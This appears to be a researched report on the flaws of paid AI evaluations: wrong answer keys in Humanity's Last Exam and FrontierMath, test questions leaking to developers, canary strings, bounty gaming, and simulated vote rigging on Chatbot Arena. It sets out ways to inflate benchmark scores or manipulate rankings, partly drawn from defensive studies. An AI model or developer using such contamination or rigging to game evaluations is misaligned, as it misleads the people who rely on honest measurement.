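The organisers responded with their own review of biology, chemistry and health questions. Phan and colleagues report that experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers. The figure would have been 25% if one dissenting expert had been enough to count against a question.

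The organisers and FutureHouse used different rules for deciding that an answer was wrong. FutureHouse counted an answer as wrong if peer-reviewed research directly conflicted with it. The organisers asked several experts and gave the question's author a chance to reply, so their 18% covers disagreements that remained after discussion. The difference in rules explains much of the 11-percentage-point gap between the two estimates. Counting every question with even one dissenting expert as wrong closes seven of those points, although the groups did not review exactly the same questions.

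Discussion can keep a correct answer from being rejected. In several cases, one reviewer knew of a decades-old paper or a basic concept that the others had missed. Phan and colleagues also note that some answers come from contributors' own experiments, which outsiders may be unable to confirm from published work. But a contributor who could lose a prize or co-authorship has a reason to defend a wrong answer, and reviewers may defer to someone who knows the subject better than they do.

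The organisers also say that the intended answer to some multiple-choice questions is the most plausible option, even if none is perfect. This defence is weaker when the question doesn't state this, because a model doesn't receive the instructions that the organisers gave their reviewers.

Phan and colleagues estimate an expert disagreement rate of 15.4% for the test as a whole. To get this figure, they audited 300 questions, removed or revised others that seemed to have similar faults, and then audited a new sample of 300. The sample size alone leaves a margin of error of about four percentage points either way. They have also promised HLE-Rolling, an edition they will update with corrections and new questions.

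Neither measure gives the exact share of wrong answer keys, since published papers can be mistaken and experts can agree on a wrong answer. Even if the lower estimates are right, wrong keys affect scores more as models improve. Suppose 15% of the keys are wrong and models never match them. A model that knows the answers to 10% of the questions loses 1.5 percentage points, but one that knows 90% loses 13.5. When the test was released, the best models scored below 15%, so wrong keys had little effect on their scores.

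### A corrected edition

In *HLE-Verified* (2026), Zhai, Wang and colleagues at Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models, reviewed all 2,500 questions. They asked outside experts to judge each question and answer, had several models attempt it, and left the decision to their own experts. If a question seemed repairable, two independent teams proposed corrections, and Alibaba's experts chose one or combined them.

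The team left 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143, and listed 689 as uncertain. The revised and uncertain questions make up 73% of the total, but their answer keys weren't necessarily wrong. Some revisions changed only the explanation or the notation, which need not affect the answer. The team also repaired questions only in five fields where experts could settle the answer, such as mathematics and chemistry, so many of the uncertain questions may be sound.

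Some corrections are debatable. In one method of speeding up language models, a draft model proposes words and a target model accepts or rejects them. One question was how often the target would accept the proposals if both were the same model. The original answer was less than 100% of the time, because small rounding differences in the hardware can change the models' calculations. Zhai and colleagues changed this to exactly 100%, which is correct in theory. An engineer could defend the original answer for a real machine, so the main fault may be that the question didn't specify whether it was about theory or practice.

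The revisions raised GPT-5.2's accuracy on text-only questions from 33% to 43%, and the other models gained between about 8 and 12 percentage points. The order of the models stayed the same. On the questions where the team had changed the wording or the answer, accuracy rose by 30 to 40 points. Comparing these gains with the overall ones suggests that such questions made up roughly a quarter of the text-only test.

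The results also support the explanation that the filter selected questions with wrong answer keys. After the corrections, GPT-5.2 answered 52% of the revised questions correctly, compared with 43% of the whole test. If the flawed questions had been as hard as the rest, the two scores should have been about equal. Many of these questions apparently got into the test because they were flawed rather than difficult.

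The team used models' answers to find errors and suggest repairs, which weakens this evidence. Its experts made the final decisions, but they may have been more likely to notice and accept corrections that models proposed, which would inflate models' scores on the revised questions. Alibaba also has a commercial interest in tests on which its models compete, though its Qwen model gained less than GPT-5.2.

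Models scored between 8% and 20% on the original versions of the revised questions, which gives a rough idea of how often they match wrong answer keys. Some of these questions had a correct key but faulty wording, so the rate for wrong keys alone could differ. At these rates, the simple formula would overstate the share of wrong keys only slightly.

### Errors in FrontierMath

Expert authors and reviewers don't guarantee correct answers either. FrontierMath is a set of problems that mathematicians wrote and vetted for the research organisation Epoch AI, with funding from OpenAI. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours to solve, and the hardest take days.

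In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch believed most of the flags were valid but planned a full human review before changing any scores. *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reports that the corrected edition, released on 12 June, addressed errors in 42% of the problems.

| Part of the test | Original problems | Corrected | Removed | Share affected |
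|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 43% |
| Tier 4 (the hardest) | 50 | 12 | 7 | 38% |

The corrections raised models' scores but left their rankings broadly similar, according to backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. The 42% covers every kind of error Epoch addressed, so the share of problems with wrong answer keys may be lower. It also doesn't show how many errors got in because problems were filtered for difficulty, since authors have more opportunities to make mistakes in long problems.

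The audit suggests a better use for models' failures: a sponsor can treat a strong model's failure as a reason to check the question before accepting it. The formula for the share of wrong keys after a filter also gives the chance that a key is wrong when a model disagrees with it. If 5% of the keys are wrong and a model solves 90% of sound problems, about a third of its disagreements with the key will come from wrong keys.

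If several models agree on an answer that differs from the official one, that is stronger evidence of an error than one model's disagreement, especially if they are confident. But models trained on similar material may share a misconception, so an expert still has to decide. The method also works poorly when the models can solve very few of the sound questions, because almost every disagreement will then be the model's mistake. Errors in the hardest tests may therefore stay hidden until models improve.

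### Ways to keep wrong keys out

A sponsor could pay critics to show that questions are flawed, pay experts to solve them independently, or withhold part of the contributor's reward until the answer passes later checks. We can compare these remedies using the original example, in which 50 of the 240 accepted questions had wrong answer keys.

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose experts earn $100 an hour. A critic spends an hour on each question and finds 70% of the wrong answer keys. An independent solver spends three hours on each question without seeing the key, solves 70% of the sound questions and gives the same answer as 5% of the wrong keys. The sponsor keeps only the questions on which the solver and the key agree. A delayed bonus makes contributors check their work more carefully, which halves the number of wrong keys they submit.

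| Remedy | Wrong keys left | Sound questions left | Share with wrong keys | Cost of experts' time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 190 | 21% | $0 |
| Paying critics | 15 | 190 | 7% | $24,000 |
| Independent solving | 2 or 3 | 133 | 2% | $72,000 |
| Delayed bonus | 25 | 195 | 11% | Depends on the later checks |

Critics are cheaper because they can concentrate on the weakest step in a contributor's explanation. But if the sponsor pays them only for the errors they find, the reward has to rise as errors become rarer. In the example, it would have to be at least $690 per error for the first round of checking to be worth a critic's time. A second round would need almost $2,000, because only 7% of the remaining questions have wrong keys. A sponsor could avoid this by paying critics a basic fee for each question plus a bonus for each confirmed error. The sponsor would also need someone to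 judge disputed objections, since a bonus gives critics a reason to object to sound answers.

HLE's error bounty shows the limits of letting critics choose which questions to check. Months after the bounty closed, FutureHouse reported a high error rate in HLE. In an open bounty, people tend to look for the errors that are easiest to find. A sponsor can make sure that someone examines every question by assigning questions to critics.

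Independent solving is the most reliable remedy in the example, but it also discards 57 sound questions that the solver got wrong. These are probably among the hardest questions, which the sponsor most wanted. The sponsor could save many of them by sending every question with conflicting answers to another expert, along with both solutions but no names. That expert would have to examine about 104 of the 240 questions.

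A delayed bonus is another way to pay in stages, and its effect depends on the size of the bonus and the chance that an error is detected. Suppose a contributor's answer has a 20% chance of being wrong, an extra hour of checking would reduce this to 5%, and the sponsor's audit catches 60% of wrong answers. The extra hour would raise the contributor's expected payment by $45 for a $500 bonus and by $450 for a $5,000 one. Someone whose time is worth $100 an hour would do the extra checking only for the larger bonus. The sponsor could strengthen the incentive by also making co-authorship depend on the audit and listing authors in order of how many of their questions pass.

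A sponsor that can't afford to have every question solved independently should consider buying fewer questions. At three hours each, checking 2,500 would cost $750,000, while checking 500 would cost $150,000. For a model that scores 40%, cutting the test to 500 questions raises the margin of sampling error from about two percentage points to about four. Correcting HLE changed GPT-5.2's score by ten points, so a small test with reliable answers could be more accurate than a large one with many errors.

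## How paid test material leaks

Even with a perfect answer key, a test gives misleading scores if its questions have already reached the developer or its models. A developer that has only the questions must still solve them or pay someone to, though it can train its model on similar ones. A leak does more damage if it includes the answers, because the model can then memorise them.

Suppose a model can solve a fraction a of the questions unaided, a random fraction s has leaked with answers, and the model recalls every leaked answer. Its score is then

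measured score = a + s(1 − a)

If one question in ten has leaked and models answer every leaked question correctly, a model that could solve 40% of the test without the leak scores 46%, and one that could solve 90% scores 91%. A leak that reaches all models equally therefore raises the scores of weak models most and narrows the gaps between models. A leak that reaches only one developer can change the ranking.

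### How a question gets out

A problem that a mathematician sells to a sponsor can be compromised before she writes it down. She may have adapted it from a published paper that models have trained on, or a paper she doesn't know about may contain part of the solution. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that the model solved a problem no earlier model had solved, apparently by finding a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the intended work. The problem's author hadn't known about the preprint. Epoch allows models to look up papers, so the model broke no rule, but the problem was easier than its author had thought.

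A mathematician paid to write a test problem may paste a draft into a chatbot to see whether it is hard enough. The chatbot's developer may keep the conversation and train on it.

A contributor who sells a question to a sponsor could later post it online, publish a paper that contains the solution, or sell it again to a company that collects training data. The sponsor can forbid resale and hold back part of the reward, but this works badly for cheap questions. If a second buyer offers $500 and the sponsor has a 20% chance of finding out, the sponsor would have to hold back more than $2,500 to make the second sale unprofitable. Contributors whose questions were rejected have even less reason to keep quiet, and a rejected draft may closely resemble an accepted question.

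The sponsor can leak a test question by storing it carelessly or sending it to too many reviewers. It may also have promised a copy to whoever funds the test. If the funder develops AI models, sharing that copy is a leak that the contributor's precautions can't prevent.

### Sending questions to the models they will test

Filtering questions for difficulty conflicts with keeping them secret, because the sponsor or contributor has to send them to current models, usually on the developers' servers, to find out whether the models fail. Contributors to Humanity's Last Exam made more than 70,000 such attempts, so the developers received far more material than the final test contains. OpenAI's servers also received answers, because GPT-4o marked the responses. The organisers published 2,500 questions anyway, so the exposure matters more for the private set they kept to check whether models had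 overfitted to the public questions, if the private questions went through the same filter.

Epoch had the same problem with Tier 4 of FrontierMath. Live Science's *AI outsmarted 30 of the world's top mathematicians at secret meeting* reports that contributors had to sign a non-disclosure agreement and discuss their math problems only on the messaging app Signal, because a language model might scan ordinary email. They earned $7,500 for each problem that OpenAI's o4-mini couldn't solve, so someone had to show the model each problem to find out whether it qualified.

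A question remains exposed after the sponsor accepts it, because every evaluation sends it out again. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* describes entering the private problems into the web apps of GPT-5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think and Grok 4 Heavy, which then had no programming interface. For data security, Epoch ran a DeepSeek model on servers belonging to Fireworks rather than DeepSeek. Evaluators can do this only when a developer releases its model for others to run.

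A sponsor can expose fewer questions by filtering them first with open models on its own computers and sending only those that survive to closed models. It can also negotiate terms that forbid the closed model's developer from keeping inputs, but it would have to trust the developer to comply.

### METR's rules for contributors

METR told contributors to its task bounty not to post tasks or solutions on the public web. Files on Google Drive or GitHub had to be private, not open to anyone with the link. Contributors had to turn off chat history if they used ChatGPT, and avoid other AI assistants, including Claude, unless they could make sure the developer wouldn't train on their data. The people who tested the tasks had to take similar precautions. Contributors could ask general questions in public comments, but had to email METR any question that would reveal part of a solution.

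METR also discouraged tasks that models might have memorised: it would probably pay no bonus if a solution was available online. But the contributor who adapted a task is often most likely to know where a solution is, and she could lose a $1,500 bonus on a $3,000 task by mentioning it. A sponsor that relies on such a rule needs to search for solutions itself.

METR considered it a good but inconclusive sign if current models didn't seem to have memorised a task. It was more confident if the contributor could also take the solution off the internet or specify a way to filter it out of training data. It also preferred tasks whose difficulty would stay the same, since someone might later post a solution or publish a software library that did the whole job.

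These rules mainly prevent accidents. METR couldn't see whether a tester had turned off chat history, and a contributor who wanted to sell a task twice could ignore the rules. METR also waived the full test for tasks such as old homework, which is at odds with the rules because other students may have posted their answers to the same assignment.

### FrontierMath and its funder

FrontierMath's contributors signed non-disclosure agreements and were told not to discuss problems by email or use the online editors Overleaf and Colab, according to *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong by a former Epoch contractor. A commenter there reported that Epoch had advertised $300 to $1,000 per problem, depending on quality, plus $2,000 a month for full-time contributors. More than 60 mathematicians took part. According to the post, most believed that only Epoch would use their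 work.

OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, which it owned. Epoch announced the test in November 2024 without naming OpenAI, because their contract required OpenAI's permission to do so. Epoch received permission shortly before 20 December, when OpenAI announced that its new o3 model had solved just over 25% of the problems. Earlier models had solved less than 2%, as Fortune (2025) noted. Epoch then acknowledged OpenAI's support but didn't mention that OpenAI could see the problems.

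After the LessWrong post appeared in January 2025, Epoch AI's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, apologised and wrote that Epoch should have made openness with its contributors a non-negotiable part of the contract. The contract was only part of the reason contributors hadn't known that an AI company was paying for the work. In *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, Epoch admitted that it had always been free to tell them this. It had told some of them, but not systematically.

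Besiroglu also said that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the material. Nat McAleese of OpenAI denied that the company had used FrontierMath data in any way to guide the development of o1 or o3. He added that hard, uncontaminated tests are extremely valuable, which gives a developer a reason not to contaminate one. Another commenter pointed out that OpenAI had held the problems only briefly before it announced o3.

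The verbal agreement was still weak protection. Several commenters objected that a developer can gain from a test without training on it, by scoring many experimental versions of a model and keeping the changes that raise the score. McAleese's denial covers this use, but only for o1 and o3, and outsiders can't verify the denial or whether the agreement was kept.

o3 scored around 10% in Epoch's own test in April 2025, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3*, compared with the 25% OpenAI reported. The two tests used different versions of the model and different sets of problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* adds that OpenAI may have let the model use more computing power or given it better supporting software. With so many differences, the gap is very weak evidence for or against leakage.

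The secrecy would have been a problem even if OpenAI had never opened the files, because some contributors might have refused to work for an AI developer. Many people also accept lower pay from a non-profit than from a company like OpenAI, according to the LessWrong post. Epoch has since promised to tell contributors about industry funding and data access before they start.

### What Epoch held out

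A *held-out set* is a group of questions that a sponsor keeps from developers to compare scores on those questions with scores on the rest. Besiroglu's apology gave the impression that Epoch already had one. Epoch later clarified that it was still finalising a set of 50 problems, and that OpenAI would receive the questions but not the solutions.

The economist Paul Romer, in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, objected that this would not test a model on problems nobody at OpenAI had seen. His objection is sound, because a company with OpenAI's resources could hire mathematicians to solve 50 problems. Epoch went further with Tier 4 and withheld some of the questions as well. By March 2026, before Epoch corrected the test, OpenAI had access to the following:

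| Part of the test | Private problems | Questions OpenAI had | Solutions OpenAI had |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 290 | 290 | 237 |
| Tier 4 | 48 | 28 | 28 |

### Reading the gap between shared and held-out scores

Suppose a model scores 60% on 500 public questions and 52% on 500 private ones. The standard error of the difference, which measures how much it would vary by chance, is

√(0.60 × 0.40 / 500 + 0.52 × 0.48 / 500) ≈ 0.031

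The gap of 8 percentage points is about 2.6 standard errors. If the model were equally good at both sets, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 1% of the time. If leakage explains the whole gap, the formula for the measured score implies that about 83 of the 500 public questions, or one in six, had leaked.

But the private questions may be harder. This can easily happen if the sponsor collects them later, because the filter then keeps only questions that newer models get wrong. The sponsor can avoid the problem by collecting all 1,000 questions first and dividing them at random. If it is too late for that, the sponsor can test a model whose developer had no access to either set. If that model also does 8 points worse on the private questions, they are probably harder.

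Epoch has published this comparison for two OpenAI models. The figures for GPT-5.2 Pro come from Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*.

| Model and part of the test | Score where OpenAI had the solutions | Score on held-out problems |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 18% (5 of 28) | 50% (10 of 20) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 25% | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1–3 | 52% | 42% |

Epoch correctly concluded that the GPT-5.2 Pro result showed no evidence of overfitting, but the result also casts doubt on the comparison. If both parts of Tier 4 were equally hard, a split at least as uneven as 5 of 28 against 10 of 20 would happen by chance only about 3% of the time. The held-out problems may well be easier, which could hide a modest leak among the others.

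In Tiers 1–3, the gap is in the direction leakage would produce, but it is not statistically significant. With only 53 held-out problems, the standard error is about 7.5 percentage points, so the gap would have to reach 15 points to be two standard errors. The comparison could rule out wholesale memorisation but would usually miss a leak that added five or ten points.

Google's results show that a company could do well on Tier 4 without OpenAI's access. *AI co-mathematician* (2026) reports that Google's mathematical research system of the same name solved 23 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems, or 48%, compared with 38% for GPT-5.4 Pro. Epoch entered the problems itself, and the system's developers did not see them. The two scores aren't directly comparable because Google's system had no limit on computing.

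In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on Tier 4, which has 41 private problems in its corrected version. If the score covers all 41, the model missed only one, so it missed at most one of the held-out problems. OpenAI's access to the solutions to the other problems can't explain that result. The held-out questions had passed through OpenAI's servers during earlier evaluations, but that alone isn't evidence that the company used them.

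### Marker strings

A sponsor can also look for traces of the test in a model by putting the same long random string, often called a *canary string*, in every file that contains test material. A model that can complete the string from its first half has almost certainly trained on something that contained it. If the string has 32 random characters, each with 16 possible values, the chance of guessing the second half is 1 in 16¹⁶, or about 1 in 18 billion billion. Developers can also search their training data for the string and remove any document that includes it.

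A model's failure to complete the string proves much less. Models don't memorise everything they train on, and someone may have copied the question without the string, as when a contributor pastes only her problem into a chatbot. Success can also mislead, because the model may have seen the string on a web page that discussed the test but contained none of its questions. A sponsor that gives each reviewer a different string may be able to tell whose copy leaked. Strings don't help against a funder that deliberately uses its copy, because the funder can delete them first.

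An error in an answer key can help show whether a model has seen the key. A model that gives the same wrong answer may have seen it, though it could also have made the same mistake as the author. By contrast, when a published FrontierMath problem contained a wording error, several models correctly answered the problem as written instead of giving the answer Epoch intended, which suggests that they had worked it out.

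### Secrecy makes errors harder to find

When Epoch announced FrontierMath, Jason Rute asked in *Zulip Chat Archive* (2024) how Epoch would keep public problems out of training data or, if the problems were private, how anyone else could run the test. Private problems are also harder to correct. FutureHouse could check the answers in Humanity's Last Exam because the organisers had published them. Epoch has published only 12 FrontierMath problems, so outsiders had little chance of finding the test's many errors. Epoch reported them only a year and a half after the launch.

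A sponsor can get much of the benefit of publishing a test by releasing a small random sample, though publication doesn't guarantee that anyone will check the questions thoroughly. If it released 50 of 500 questions and outsiders found errors in 20, the estimated error rate would be roughly 40%, give or take 14 percentage points, which is high enough to justify reviewing the rest. Replacing the 50 questions at $1,000 each would cost $50,000. If questions are too expensive to replace, the sponsor could pay independent experts who don't work for a developer to check them under a confidentiality agreement. Once models solve nearly every question, as GPT-6 Astra apparently does on Tier 4, secrecy protects so little that the sponsor might as well publish the whole test.

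Another option is to use questions that nobody has answered. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes a collection of problems that mathematicians have seriously tried and failed to solve. Epoch includes a problem only if a computer can verify a proposed solution, so there is no answer key to leak or get wrong. However, such a test gives little information about models that can't solve any of the problems. GPT-5.4 Pro solved none of them, although it had solved half the private problems in Tiers 1–3. And once someone publishes a solution, later models can look it up, so Epoch would have to replace the problem with another unsolved one.

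## Coordinated gaming of rewards

Even a test with correct answers and no leaks can give a false result if people work together to influence it. *Coordinated gaming* means several people or accounts acting together to collect more rewards, or shift a result further, than their work justifies. It doesn't include ordinary teamwork, such as two researchers finding a jailbreak together and splitting the reward, because the sponsor still gets what it paid for.

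| Form | Example | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| One person with many accounts | A contributor reports the same flaw under four names | Predicted from the incentives |
| Pooling or trading findings | Two groups that the sponsor believes are independent exchange results | Predicted from the incentives |
| Abuse by an insider or reviewer, alone or with a contributor | A triager resubmits someone else's report | Documented at HackerOne in 2022 |
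| Planting a flaw in order to report it | An author hides an error in a test question, and a friend claims the reward for finding it | Predicted from the incentives |
| Steering a test | A developer's supporters flood a public test with requests that a rival's model handles badly | Simulated with real votes |

### Why shared rewards invite fake accounts

If a sponsor splits $1,000 equally among everyone who reports a flaw, an honest contributor with one rival gets $500. If she reports it from four accounts, she has sent four of the five reports and gets $800. With k accounts, her share is

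$1,000 × k / (k + 1)

The second account adds $167, the third $83 and the fourth $50. If her rival also opens four accounts, each of them gets $500 again, but the sponsor must check eight reports instead of two. At $150 per check, that costs $1,200, which is more than the reward.

Drawing lots for the whole prize, as in the model by Gersbach and colleagues, doesn't help. Someone with four accounts, against one rival with a single account, would have an 80% chance of winning, which is again worth $800 on average.

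Researchers who study auctions call a rule *false-name-proof* if nobody can gain by using extra identities. A sponsor could get this property by halving everyone's payment for each additional report of the same flaw. One reporter would receive $1,000, two would receive $500 each, and three would receive $250 each. A contributor with one rival would then earn $500 in total with either one or two accounts, and only $250 with four. But five honest people who found the same flaw independently would get only $62.50 each. A spiteful contributor could also open a second account to halve her rival's payment without reducing her own total.

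Paying only the first reporter removes the gain from sending copies of a report, but people can still use fake accounts to get around a limit on submissions per person or to make variants of one jailbreak look like the work of different people. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b contest limited each team to five issues, and a sponsor can enforce such a limit only if it knows who is on each team.

### Hoarding and pooling

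First-reporter rules can also reward people for keeping quiet. Suppose a contributor expects the reward for a jailbreak to rise from $25,000 to $50,000 in 30 days, with a 1% chance each day that someone else reports it first. If she waits, she has a 74% chance of getting $50,000, which is worth about $37,000 on average. If everyone who knows about the jailbreak agrees to wait, most of the risk disappears and the flaw stays open for another month. A large group would find it hard to maintain this agreement, because any member could break it and collect $25,000 at once. A sponsor can make waiting less attractive by not announcing increases in advance.

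Pooling does more damage when the sponsor relies on contributors being independent. In the earlier capture-recapture example, one group found 20 flaws and another found 15, with six in common, so the sponsor estimated that 21 remained unfound. If the groups secretly exchanged results, each could submit all 29 distinct flaws. A sponsor that pays each group for everything it finds would pay for 58 findings instead of 35. The formula would estimate a total of 29 flaws, and the sponsor would conclude that it had found them all.

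### Paying people to agree

Sponsors often need people to judge things that have no answer key, such as whether a model's answer is dangerous. They can pay reviewers for agreeing with each other. Suppose half of the answers are dangerous, each reviewer is right 80% of the time, and a reviewer earns $10 when her verdict matches a colleague's. Two honest reviewers will agree 68% of the time, so each earns $6.80 per answer on average. If they arrange to call everything dangerous, each earns $10 per answer without reading any of them. One person with two reviewer accounts could do the same alone.

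*Peer prediction* schemes use one person's answers to score another's when nobody knows the truth. They usually guarantee that honesty earns the highest score as long as everyone else is honest, so they don't protect against a group that has agreed on its answers. Some schemes take the rate at which two reviewers' verdicts match on the same item and subtract the rate at which they match on different items. Two reviewers who always say "dangerous" then score zero, because both rates are 1. Honest reviewers in the example score 0.68 − 0.50 = 0.18. But if two reviewers agree to call every odd-numbered answer dangerous and every even-numbered one safe, they score 1 − 0.50 = 0.50 without reading any of the answers.

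The sponsor can mix in answers whose correct verdict it already knows. It could pay $10 for each correct verdict on those and keep the simple agreement payment for the rest, but it would need to know the verdict for just over half of the answers before reviewers earned more by being honest than by always saying "dangerous". It would be cheaper to pay reviewers a flat fee and stop hiring those who do badly on a small number of known cases.

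### An insider at HackerOne

In 2022, a HackerOne employee used other people's reports to claim bounties. The employee triaged reports for several customers' programmes and had access to HackerOne's systems from 4 April to 23 June, according to The Hacker News' *HackerOne Bug Bounty* (2022). The employee passed vulnerability information from those reports to customers anonymously, outside the platform, and received bounties in a handful of cases through a false account.

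The Stack reports that the employee contacted seven customers. On 22 June, one of them alerted HackerOne to a message that looked like a duplicate, because the customer doubted the match was a coincidence. The sender had also used intimidating language, according to HackerOne's account in Slashdot's *How Bug Bounty Platform HackerOne Handled Its Own 'Internal Threat' Actor*. HackerOne identified the employee and cut off their access in under 24 hours, then dismissed them. Dark Reading's *HackerOne Employee Fired for Stealing and Selling Bug Reports for Personal Gain* notes that HackerOne also said it was changing its security controls to prevent a repeat.

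The investigation began because the customer was suspicious, so the scheme might have run longer if the message had been more polite. Genuine duplicates made the employee's copies harder to detect, and a first-reporter rule offered little protection because the copies arrived through a different channel. A sponsor that uses a platform should compare any outside report with those already on the platform before paying.

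A triager in an AI bounty could similarly sell a reported universal jailbreak to an attacker, or delay the report while an accomplice submits a copy. OpenAI pays up to $50,000 for such a jailbreak. The sponsor can reduce this risk by limiting who can open each report and logging each access. It should also date reports from when they arrive, not from when a triager first reads them.

### Planting a flaw and reporting it

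Someone who helps build a system can plant a flaw in it and have a friend report the flaw. The opportunity is greatest where a sponsor pays outsiders both to create something and to find faults in it, as with test questions. In an earlier example, critics needed at least $690 per error to make checking worth their time. If the sponsor pays $500 for a question and $690 for an error in it, an author and a critic who collude can earn $1,190 from a question they know is wrong.

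Withholding the author's reward until the question passes later checks helps only if the author stands to lose at least as much as the critic gains from a planted error. If the sponsor withholds the full $500 and the author forfeits it, the pair still earns $690, $190 more than an honest author would get. Any bonus critics earn per error should therefore be smaller than the amount withheld from the author. The sponsor could also choose each question's critic at random, so that an author can't pick who checks her work.

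A sponsor that plants its own flaws to motivate contributors also has to show that it isn't cheating. Gersbach and colleagues suggest that it publish a cryptographic commitment before the search begins. This is a coded record that hides the flaw until the sponsor opens it to prove what it planted. They also suggest giving priority to reports from people who have found the planted flaw, since finding it suggests careful work. That would help with the flood of poor reports, but one member of a group could find the flaw and tell the others. With test questions, the sponsor can prevent this by giving each reviewer different planted errors. Sharing is harder to prevent when everyone is searching the same model.

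### Rigging votes on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, since renamed Arena, ranks models by public vote. A user types a request, sees answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. Voters aren't paid, but a high rank brings a developer publicity and customers. People who bet on the ranking can also have a financial motive to manipulate it. Struct lists a betting market on whether Meta will have the top model this year, and the Arena ranking will settle the bets.

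Arena gives each model a rating and assumes that the chance of model A beating model B is

P(A beats B) = eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ)

where a and b are the two ratings. It then chooses the ratings that best fit all the votes together. A model's rank therefore depends on its rivals' results as well as its own, and a vote between two other models can change it.

In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025) simulated an attacker using 1.7 million past votes. They recognised a chosen model's answers with more than 95% accuracy, even though the models' names were hidden. They write that moving a model one place takes fewer than 1,000 votes, though their results for the top five models range from 163 to 3,125. Raising the fifth-placed model to first took 3,127 votes, while raising the last of 129 models by four places took 381.

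These figures make rigging look easier than it is, because the attacker votes only when the chosen model comes up. To cast those 3,127 votes, the attacker would need about 206,000 requests. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) simulates an attacker who votes strategically in every contest instead. With 20,000 votes, this raised a model by about ten places on average, compared with four when the attacker influenced only the model's own contests. In a more realistic test with 25 models, the average gain was three to five places.

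Defences can make such attacks much more expensive. Huang and colleagues estimate the attacker's cost as

cost = (N / m) × cost per account + N × cost per request + preparation

where N is the number of requests and m the number that each account may make. Without defences, the total is about $440, nearly all of it for preparation. If each account could make only 100 requests, the attacker would need 2,060 accounts to make 206,000 requests. If Arena also ignored repeated prompts, each new one would cost the attacker about $2.20 to prepare, or roughly $450,000 in all.

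Detecting suspicious votes is less reliable. Min and colleagues tested a filter that discards unlikely results, such as a weak model beating a strong one, and their attacker still gained at least six places. Huang and colleagues found that an attacker could avoid detection by voting in line with the public ranking in contests that didn't matter to it. Arena could catch this by publishing slightly altered rankings, but that would make them less accurate for everyone else.

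Both studies used simulations to avoid corrupting the real ranking. Arena already had some defences, such as protection against bots, and was adding others. In early 2025 it said it knew of no attempts at manipulation, but this is only weak evidence that nobody had tried, since a careful attacker's votes can look normal.

Careless voting can have similar effects. *Text-to-Image Models Leave Identifiable Signatures* (2025) cites an experiment by Zhao and colleagues in which replacing or diluting the voting record with 10% hostile or low-quality votes moved a model by up to five places. Researchers at MIT and IBM changed which model ranked first by removing two of 57,477 votes, according to The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns*. The two models that swapped places were both versions of GPT-4. A large prize for first place would therefore reward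 a difference that two votes can reverse. A sponsor would do better to treat models with nearly equal ratings as tied and split the prize.

### Steering a test with honest votes

A rival can also change a ranking without casting dishonest votes, by choosing which questions the models face. In *Leaderboard Hacking*, Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) started with about 100,000 Arena votes on 55 models and added up to 10,000 contests, with results copied from real ones, in whichever language most favoured a chosen model. This raised models by up to 15 places. One rose from 33rd to 18th with extra prompts in Hungarian. Adding as few as 500 prompts could shift some ranks.

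Fleisig and colleagues also tested adding copies of other models that the chosen model tends to beat. This alone raised models by up to 15 places. Combining it with selected prompts raised one model by 45 places, but only nine of the 55 models gained more than ten. The number of added contests needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of real votes, so an effect that took 10,000 contests in this sample might take 500,000 on Arena's main text ranking, which has more than five million votes. They did not try any of this on a live ranking.

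Checking voters for dishonesty won't detect this kind of steering, because every vote reflects a real preference. The organiser can instead group prompts by language or subject and give each group a fixed weight, so that extra Hungarian prompts don't make Hungarian count for more. Limiting the number of near-identical models would help against copies. Fleisig and colleagues also tried giving more weight to wins by strong models. The largest gain from adding copies then fell from 15 places to eight, but the average gain rose slightly, from 2.74 to 2.81.

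Paid tests can also favor some models over others when nobody intends it. Epoch paid for Tier 4 problems that OpenAI's o4-mini couldn't solve, which makes the collection harder for that model than for an equally capable one. A rival's employees could create this bias deliberately by submitting problems that their own model handles well. A sponsor can limit the effect by choosing the mix of subjects in advance and testing submissions on models from several developers.

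### What the defences cost contributors

**Identity checks** make fake accounts more expensive. When reporters split a $1,000 reward, a second account earns a reporter at most $167 more, so opening one loses money if getting past the check costs more than that. With a $50,000 reward, a second account earns up to $8,333 more, and some people would lend their identity for less. Checks also don't stop real people from pooling their findings.

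Identity checks are most burdensome for people who report under pseudonyms, such as many of curl's contributors, and for people without documents that the sponsor accepts. Wang and colleagues note that Google paid 632 researchers from 68 countries in 2023, so a large programme may have to check many kinds of identity documents. Logging in to Arena is no burden for most users, but Huang and colleagues warn that people may behave differently once they are no longer anonymous. A sponsor can let contributors report under a pseudonym and ask for identification only before a large payment. An independent company could then confirm that each account belongs to a different person without giving the sponsor their names.

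**Separating the reviewer from the payer** means that one person decides whether a report is valid, ideally without seeing who sent it, and another approves the payment. A corrupt reviewer then needs an accomplice to get a false report paid. This would not have stopped HackerOne's employee, who took information from reports instead of approving false ones. Hiding names may help unknown contributors get a fair review, but a second approval takes time, and small projects may not have a second person to give it.

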